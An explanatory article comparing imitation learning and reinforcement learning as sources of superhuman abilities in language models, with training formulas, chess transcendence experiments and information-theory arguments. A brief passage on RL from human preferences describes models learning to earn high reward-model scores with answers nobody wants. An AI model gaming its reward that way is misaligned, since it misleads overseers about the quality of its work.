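# Imitation and reinforcement learning as routes to superhuman AI capabilities

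## Two kinds of training, and what counts as superhuman

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers set the parameters by training, and today's strongest models go through two kinds. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce examples, mostly things that people wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what may follow human-level AI, describes the resulting models as already superhuman in many respects. How much each kind of training contributed to this is an open question.

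If abilities beyond human level come mainly from RL, they should tend to appear first in tasks that are easy to score reliably. A program can check a mathematical proof or test a computer exploit in seconds, whereas finding out whether a message changed someone's mind means asking the person. If imitation can also produce abilities beyond human level, the order in which they will appear is harder to predict.

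### Prediction and score

Before training starts, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then works through the text and, at each position, predicts the next token from the ones before it. Training reduces a quantity known as the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid \dots)$ for the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the sum. A probability of 0.05 would add 3.0, and training would adjust the parameters to make "Paris" more likely. A model with the lowest possible loss would predict each next token with the same probability that the people who wrote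 the text would produce it. The formula has no term for truth or skill, so a mistake in the text counts as much as a correct proof of the same length.

RL replaces the collected text with the model's own output. In this setting researchers speak of the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set the problem out for language models: the situation is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. When the only score $R(x,y)$ arrives after the complete answer $y$, the objective is the average score, taken over prompts from a training set and answers that the model itself generates:

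$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Training raises this average in small steps, of which the basic form is the policy-gradient update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains the update as a product. The gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction to move the parameters to make answer $y$ more likely. The bracket measures how good the answer was against a baseline $b$, often the average score of several attempts at the same prompt, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The average is 0.25, so the right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

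The K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, used a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also divides these weights by the spread of scores in the group. They discarded any group whose attempts all scored the same, because such a group doesn't show how to change the model. So under a pure right-or-wrong score, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. This is a large part of why RL on language models starts from a model that has already learned by imitation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that a language model has an enormous number of possible actions, and one with random parameters would almost never earn a reward.

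The two methods are more similar than their names suggest. The imitation step is the same expression, with the text taken from a collection and the bracket fixed at 1. RL changes the source of the text and the weight on it. It can lower the probability of the model's own mistakes and raise the probability of an answer that no person ever wrote. Imitation can raise the probability of such an answer only if somebody has first put it into the training text, which developers now do on a large scale.

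### From base model to finished model

The leading laboratories publish little about how they train their models. The K2 Team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released its data, training logs and intermediate versions of its models, so its largest model is a good example. It has about 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The next stage, called mid-training, used another 1.9 trillion tokens, which were chosen more carefully. The training objective stayed the same, but the length of text the model could take in at once grew from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

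A base model is a model at the end of pretraining, before any RL, and it continues the text it is given. In an example from The RLHF Book, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama generation, produces a two-sentence answer and stops.

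Supervised fine-tuning produces the first part of that difference. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually questions with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method OpenAI carried over to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

The next step in the classic order is RL from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and RL then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so the language model can learn to earn high scores with answers that nobody would like. To limit this, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language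 model's probabilities move away from those it had before RL. The penalty therefore keeps the language model close to an imitator of human text.

The newest stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the score comes from an outcome such as a passed test or a matching final answer. Lambert notes that many teams have dropped the penalty at this stage, and the K2 Team used none. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the model's output close to what people would have written. The K2 Team used RL to train five versions of its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their parameters into one model and finished with more supervised fine-tuning.

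Some "checkable" rewards are simpler to compute than others. A program can count how many formatting rules an answer obeys, but the reward for the knowledge-work version came from another language model, which checked the submitted files against a list of criteria. That is close to a reward model. Pan and colleagues argue that the types of RL used on language models differ mainly in what the reward represents, and much less in the algorithm.

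### Where the stages run together

Pretraining can include synthetic text, and post-training can include a large share of imitation. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, including rewritten documents, worked mathematical solutions and code reasoning. From the start of mid-training, well before any RL on the new model, the team also trained it on agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model searching, running code or calling other software. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training and RL took 4.7, although these figures understate the RL work because the team trained its specialised versions in parallel.

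Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating examples that another model produced, is the hardest case to classify. The RLHF Book describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of training to make its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 worked solutions from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL, and then put it through a long run of RL. It then collected about 800,000 samples, mostly from the improved model, fine-tuned on the good ones, and finished with more RL. Both fine-tuning steps use the imitation loss, but much of what they pass on is a way of solving problems that was first learned through RL.

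Distillation trains the student model by imitation, but the ability it passes on comes at least partly from the RL used to train the teacher. This affects how to interpret a very common kind of experiment, in which researchers compare a base model with the same model after RL. If the base model's pretraining text already contained solutions from models trained with RL, the comparison measures only the effect of additional RL and understates RL's total contribution.

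### Superhuman compared with whom

A claim that a system is superhuman must specify a task and the group of people the system is compared with. The most explicit scale for this comparison is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly a person's breadth of abilities. The scale grades performance separately from breadth, so a program with a single skill can reach the top grade.

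| Level | Performance it requires | Single-purpose example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
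| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero (board games), AlphaFold (protein structure) |

From the "Competent" level upwards, the percentiles are relative only to people who have the skill. For example, a test of written English ranks the system among people who are literate and fluent in English.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the widely repeated claim was that it scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. One Useful Thing, a newsletter on AI, reported a re-analysis that put it in the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 therefore beat most candidates, and presumably almost anyone without legal training, but it was about average among those who passed and far below the best of them. The newsletter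 adds that passing the bar exam does not make anyone a good lawyer, a limitation of the test that applies whichever group is used for comparison.

Other papers use different standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and who work on the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and finds that the systems of its time were narrower than such a person overall but far stronger on some specific tasks. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term artificial superintelligence for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaGo because it only plays Go.

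An uneven capability profile matters for safety as well as for definitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* suggests that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and calls that a potentially dangerous combination.

The choice of comparison group also changes what training has to achieve. Internet text includes the work of specialists, so a model that imitates it well should outperform a layperson on many questions without any RL. But nobody has written down examples of play or argument better than the best person's. To exceed that level, an imitator would have to do something more, such as combine what different people know or average out their mistakes.

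### Compute, change and necessity

People who ask whether pretraining or RL "matters more" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

Where developers have published figures, pretraining uses most of the compute, meaning the amount of calculation. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on RL for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. The K2 Team also report that pretraining took most of their compute. But Lambert describes RL's share as growing quickly, and some experimental evidence supports increasing it. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human chess games and then by RL on chess puzzles, looking for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. For their 20-million-parameter model, RL's share at the best-performing points rose from 5% to 32% as total compute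 increased.

Which stage of training changes the model most depends on what one measures. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 almost entirely by redoing its post-training. Such cases led Lambert and others to hold, for a while, an "elicitation" view, in which pretraining supplies most of the potential and later stages draw it out. Lambert now thinks that view will hold only for light post-training, and no longer for the compute-heavy kind that leading laboratories do.

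A large change in score can be hard to interpret. During RL, the training score of the knowledge-work version of K2-Horizon rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. That score included penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls, and when the K2 Team excluded them, it rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from cleaner tool use. The rest could be new ability or greater reliability at things the model could already do some of the time. Researchers try to distinguish these two using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

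The last question, and the most important for forecasting, is which stage a model needs in order to pass human level on a given task. A stage's share of the compute doesn't settle this, because a stage that uses only 5% could still be one the model can't do without. The answer also varies by domain. As Shen and colleagues recall, AlphaGo started from imitation of human games, and its successor AlphaZero dropped that step and became stronger by playing against itself. In language, nobody has a practical way to drop imitation. So imitation can be unnecessary in principle for one task and unavoidable for another on any budget developers could afford, and the same may be true of RL.

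Some kinds of evidence bear on these questions more directly than others. Theory can show that imitation can surpass human level under stated assumptions, but not how often real training data meet them. Controlled experiments in games and on language models can vary one training stage while holding the rest fixed. This makes them the most direct evidence on whether a stage is necessary, though most use models far smaller than the leading ones. Observations of frontier systems show what a whole training pipeline can achieve, but not how much each stage contributed. Capability tests can compare a system with a specific human group on a specific task, but they don't show which stage produced the result. Randomised trials can measure how a model affects people's opinions or their performance at work, but they can trace the effect to a kind of training only if they compare models that differ solely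 in that respect. Until their dates arrive, forecasts are evidence only of what informed people expect.

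## How imitation can exceed the people it learns from

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them, even though nothing in the pretraining loss rewards skill as such. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the chess games of weak players, and two of the three models went on to play better than anyone whose games they had seen. The researchers call this transcendence, which they define as achieving a higher average score on a set of test cases than the best single source of the training data. The comparison is only with those sources, so a model can transcend a group of beginners and still lose to a good club player.

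There are two separate reasons to expect a model to exceed the people it imitates. Predicting a text can require inferences that its author never had to make, and a model that learns from many people can pool what they know. The argument from prediction is broader and harder to test.

### What it takes to predict a text

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Writing a line is easy, because it only requires multiplying two primes, such as 89 and 97, to get 8,633. A language model such as GPT-4 reads the line from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to work out the factors to predict the rest. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can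 still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product.

Much ordinary text has the same structure. Scientists run an experiment and then write down the result, but the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. A reporter writes about an election after the votes are counted. An author may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token. Even mistakes are hard to predict. A teacher who can tell which error a pupil will make next usually understands the subject better than the pupil does. Yudkowsky credits the shortest version of the argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a "shadow".

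This does refute the simple claim that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data. The loss keeps falling as a model gets better at factoring or at predicting the results of experiments, even past human level. Even a commenter who called part of the essay's reasoning invalid didn't dispute that.

Commenters objected more to the statement that the models' task is harder than "being an actual human". A task's difficulty depends on the standard of performance. Predicting text about as well as a typical person can is presumably no harder than being a typical person, but no one could predict it perfectly. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it is possible to do the task better than humans can, as with chess. But this is true of almost every task, and it doesn't establish how far above human level training will take a model. He himself writes that GPTs obviously won't learn to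 factor large numbers.

Imitation training may also reward superhuman inference only weakly, because the loss is averaged over all tokens and most tokens are ordinary. If one token in a million requires an inference that no person could make, going from near-certain failure on those tokens (a loss of 10) to certain success lowers the average loss by 0.00001. A model of limited size can usually lower its average loss more by learning something common.

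Another problem is that a model that can predict people can't automatically outperform them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. She doesn't have to share the character's limitations, but the audience still sees the errors. Similarly, a model that predicted perfectly would continue a weak player's game with weak moves.

A model that learned to predict the list of primes would produce the factors on request, and would do so better than anyone who saw only the product. Whoever made the list started from the primes, just as the scientists had seen their result and the reporter had seen the votes, so the text contains answers that its author didn't have to deduce from the words before them. Wherever people record outcomes after the fact, a model that imitates the record has to learn to forecast them. A chess player choosing a move has only the position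 to go on, as the model does, so a perfect imitator plays about as well as the players it learned from, and any improvement must come from something other than imitation.

The question still matters for working out which part of training produces which ability, although one reviewer of the essay wrote in 2024 that it no longer mattered in practice because developers no longer train models only to predict human text.

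### Averaging out individual mistakes

Zhang and colleagues turned the chess player's case into a theorem. Let $k$ players supply the training games, and let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$. If each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move, a model with unlimited data learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar f$. The expected score $R$ of this mixture is the average of the players' scores, so it can't exceed the best of them:

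$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

This holds when the model picks its moves at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. In practice, developers often sharpen those probabilities with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes it choose its likeliest option almost every time. If 60% of players would find the right move in a position and the other 40% would split evenly among four wrong ones, the model plays the right move 60% of the time at temperature 1, 90% at 0.5, and 99.7% at 0.25. Low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players, which the right move wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong one, even without a majority.

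In that position, the model does no better than the players who found the right move. It outperforms them over many positions because they make mistakes elsewhere, where other players outvote them. When most players make the same mistake, voting makes it more frequent. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the model does so 60% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly every time at temperatures close to 0.

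Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best source. They show that two idealised cases meet this condition. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. The model recovers the best move as long as the player doesn't always play at random. In the second, each player in a group plays perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest. Both proofs assume that the errors are random and that the model has unlimited data covering every position in the test. Real players' errors are at best partly random, so only experiments can show how much averaging helps.

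The experiment used human games from Lichess, a free chess website whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. The researchers trained three transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Each had 50 million parameters, and they were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models were not given a board or the rules. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three different levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

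At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. In a Stockfish analysis of 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

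The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 never exceeded that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. As evidence, they found that players' choices in the same position varied less at higher rating caps. But they could measure this only in positions common enough to recur, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and they compared just three sets of games. Alternatively, a model that has 50 million parameters and isn't given the board position may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

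Either way, this is far from superhuman play. Even at the low temperature, the model with the 1000 cap should lose more games than it wins against the weakest Stockfish level in the test. If stronger players' errors really are less random, averaging will help least with the best players, whom a superhuman model would have to beat. The researchers also tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers too, so the effect isn't specific to chess. They say they have shown that a model can remove errors, but have no evidence that it can find solutions that a human expert could not.

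An imitator can play far better chess if it learns from a stronger player. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind distilled Stockfish's ability into a transformer by training it on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The transformer reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people without looking ahead through possible moves as Stockfish does, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. It was larger than the models trained with rating caps and received the board position as input, so we can't tell from this comparison why the model with the 1500 cap didn't exceed it. The result shows that a model can reach grandmaster level by imitating a superhuman program, but not that it can surpass the best people this way.

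### Choosing between people and combining them

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to transcendence, where a model outperforms the people it learns from. In skill denoising, the model averages out individual people's errors. In skill selection, it answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person had all of.

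Selection works because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer has the opposite scores, and a test has equal numbers of both kinds. Each expert scores 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates the mixture also scores 60%. If the lawyer instead writes 80% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 80% of the cryptography text, then with no change of temperature the model scores 78%.

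Abreu and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality. For two sources $a$ and $b$, let $r_x(f_a)$ be the expected score of $a$ on question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a text on $x$ comes from $a$. The model can beat both sources only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

In words, the source that is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects. Unlike averaging, selection can work even when everyone outside a field shares the same misconception, provided that the specialists write more. It fails on subjects where misinformed people write more than informed ones.

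To test the three routes, the researchers built a fictional world by taking the structure of a real database of facts and replacing the names with invented ones, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, produced paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained small language models on those paragraphs.

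Averaging was tested with 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. A model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time, but when it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. With selection, the model's accuracy was close to 100% even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, given enough experts writing mainly about their own areas.

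Combining facts from different experts was much harder. A question might ask for the birthplace of a novel's author, when one expert knows who wrote the novel and another knows where that person was born. The researchers used a larger model, with 1 billion parameters, and it learned nearly all of the single facts. They also trained it on 80,000 examples of linked facts, each within one expert's knowledge. On questions that required linking facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step before answering, called a chain of thought, it was right more than 60% of the time.

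The chain of thought helped because it broke the problem up. Once the model has written the author's name, one of the experts could answer the remaining question, so selection is enough. Current systems write very long chains of thought, which should make it easier for them to combine what different people know, although part of that skill comes from RL.

Abreu and colleagues built the favourable conditions into their data. They generated independent errors for the averaging test and used a setting that kept the experts in the selection test to their own areas. The experiments therefore confirm how each mechanism works, but they can't show how often text from the internet meets these conditions. They also leave out what the researchers call skill discovery, meaning abilities that none of the sources had even in part, which is where the case for a ceiling is strongest.

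### The case for a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, formerly head of RL research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, is the best-known statement of the case against relying on imitation alone. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people is enough to reach competence in many tasks, but that on its own it "has not and likely cannot" achieve superhuman intelligence across many important ones. They write that most of the data good enough to improve a strong model is already used up or soon will be. They also argue that existing data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people understand. They see a similar limit in RL from human preferences, since a person who rates answers won't reward a strategy whose value they fail to see.

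They also argue that a model trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned as Newton did. People got beyond these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world. This is a serious problem for averaging, because nearly everyone shared the error. Sampling at a low temperature would only have made the model repeat the error more consistently. Selection wouldn't have helped either, since there was no informed minority to select.

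As an alternative, Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. The reward would come from measurements such as exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. It could also come from people, as long as they report an effect they have experienced, such as whether a cake tasted good, instead of judging the recipe in advance. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through RL. They use "RL" to mean any learning by trial and error, including when a model adapts to feedback within a conversation while its parameters stay the same. They also accept that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning from experience.

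Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further and aims to do without human data. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". The hope is that such a system would rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. The British government invested through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), which also offers the companies it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. By September, Silver had hired six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft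 II.

The plan applies to language and science an approach that worked in Go, where AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It will have to overcome the obstacle Shen and colleagues described, that language models starting from random parameters almost never earn a reward. Investment on this scale shows that some well-informed people think the plan is worth trying, but it is weak evidence that learning from human data has a ceiling. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind itself, still expect language models to advance much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

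The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects progress from imitation to slow, though not necessarily stop, near the top of the human range. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares a language model to a developing country. A poor country can grow fast by adopting techniques that others have already invented, but once it has caught up it has to find new ones, and growth slows. RL systems for Go and Atari games passed through the human range without slowing down. Ord's expectation is hard to check on today's leading models because their developers add RL before release, so a smooth rise past human level could come from either kind of training.

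### How firm the ceiling is

Existing data can contain the evidence for a discovery that nobody has yet made. Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. Training a model to predict the next entry in Brahe's tables would favour the ellipse, because it fits the entries better than a combination of circles does. The same holds for conclusions that follow from facts in two fields whose specialists never read each other's work.

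Real models do not always draw such conclusions. Without a chain of thought, the model that Abreu and colleagues trained got about two-thirds of the cross-expert questions wrong, although it had learned nearly all of the separate facts. Their preliminary trials suggested that a larger model would do little better, and they cite 2023 work that found the same kind of gap at every model size tested. These questions also required joining only two known facts, which is a much smaller step than Kepler's.

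The evidence that progress from human data is slowing has more than one possible explanation. Ord points out that developers have scaled up pretraining very little since GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. This could be because models had little left to learn from human text, because good text was running short, or because developers had found that RL was a better use of the same chips.

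Some of the disagreement is about which people the model has to beat. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Few if any people have that range, but selection is enough to explain how the chatbot does. Silver and Sutton are concerned with going beyond what the best specialists in a field know. Imitation could therefore produce a system that outscores every individual on a broad enough test without adding to knowledge in any of the subjects tested. Such a system could still be dangerous if a harmful task needs several kinds of expertise that one person rarely has.

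Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* gives a different reply. It accepts that human data will run out, but expects this to slow progress without halting it. According to Forethought, developers currently get better data by improving text from the internet, paying experts for demonstrations and building RL tasks in which a model has to reproduce software that people wrote. These methods all draw on existing human skill, so they stop working above human level, and AI systems will then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought notes that RL can already generate data of superhuman quality. Other models could then learn from that data by imitation, much as Ruoss and colleagues' chess model learned from Stockfish.

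Silver and Sutton object that a model will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. Sutton has since become more critical. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The objection to fixed procedures is weaker when the data comes from a model that keeps improving through RL. DeepSeek partly did this when it fine-tuned R1 on samples that came mostly from a version improved by RL.

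## How much reinforcement learning can teach

RL can produce better-than-human examples for other models to imitate only if it can first teach one model something that people haven't written down. Each attempt gives that model very little to learn from. After hours of work on a programming task, it may receive only a pass or fail, whereas a model in pretraining gets the right answer at every token.

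### Information per token and per attempt

Information theory measures this difference in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits when it happens, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord used this measure to compare pretraining with RL. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's, each token would carry about 16 bits for a model that knew nothing and about 11 for one that knew only how common each token is. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token then carries about 3 bits.

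As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store around $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The close match is partly luck, because no model learns everything in its text or uses its storage perfectly, and he suspects these two inefficiencies roughly cancel out.

In RL, the model writes the tokens itself, so they bring it no information from outside. Only the score does. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in a pass-or-fail score is

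$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information per attempt peaks at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. A pass on a 1% task provides 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts on average, and each failure provides 0.014. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that turning a competent model into a very reliable one therefore takes a lot of training.

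A complete attempt is called an episode. Ord assumed episodes of 10,000 tokens for the first generation of reasoning models, since DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 on each problem from a mathematics competition and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guessed a million tokens. Late pretraining therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as RL with the shorter episodes, and 3 million times as much as RL with the longer ones. At a 1% pass rate, the ratio for the shorter episodes rises to about 370,000.

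The gap per hour of chip time is even wider, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to write its own one at a time. The gap also grows with the length of the task, since a model that trains on month-long projects gets at most one bit from each.

### Why so few bits can matter

Ord urged caution about these ratios. They compare upper limits, and a model may fall further short of the limit in pretraining than in RL. Developers can also give partial credit, and a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits. That would cut the ratio for 10,000-token episodes from 30,000 to about 940, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt passed is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

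The difference in value is central to Beren Millidge's explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with results in practice. By his account, RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and it can produce strong gains in ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

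Millidge's explanation is that RL provides few bits of information but all of them concern the task, whereas most of the many bits from pretraining do not. Predicting a particular word in the middle of a worked solution usually has little to do with whether the solution is correct. If a developer wants correct solutions, predicting all those words adds noise that can drown out the useful signal.

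He compares RL to a familiar effect in pretraining. When developers reduce the size of the training steps, random variation between batches of text matters less, and the loss falls quickly as the model picks up finer patterns. Pretraining spreads that improvement thinly over everything in the text, while RL concentrates it on one kind of task and leaves performance on others about the same or slightly worse.

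Millidge calls his essay speculative, and one piece of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says RL works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. But the model wrote those tokens, so they carry no more outside information than they do in RL. Fine-tuning on successes only makes successful attempts more likely, while RL also makes failed ones less likely. RL therefore makes better use of the same pass-or-fail bit, and the comparison doesn't test how valuable the bits in human text are.

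His main argument doesn't depend on that comparison. He accepts that the argument is limited, because a few well-aimed bits can teach a model only behaviour close to what it already does. RL couldn't teach a model a language from scratch, for example, because that would take far too many bits.

### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$. At a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 3,000 years on average. If the model got each step right 95% of the time, it would complete the task 36% of the time.

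| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{-20}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.9% |

The last column matters because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and a group often has only 16 attempts. At 70% accuracy per step, only about one group in 80 would contain a success. At 90%, most groups would. Training on such a task can therefore look hopeless even when the model gets most steps right, then progress quickly once the model improves slightly. Real tasks are often easier than this calculation suggests, because a model can notice a mistake and go back.

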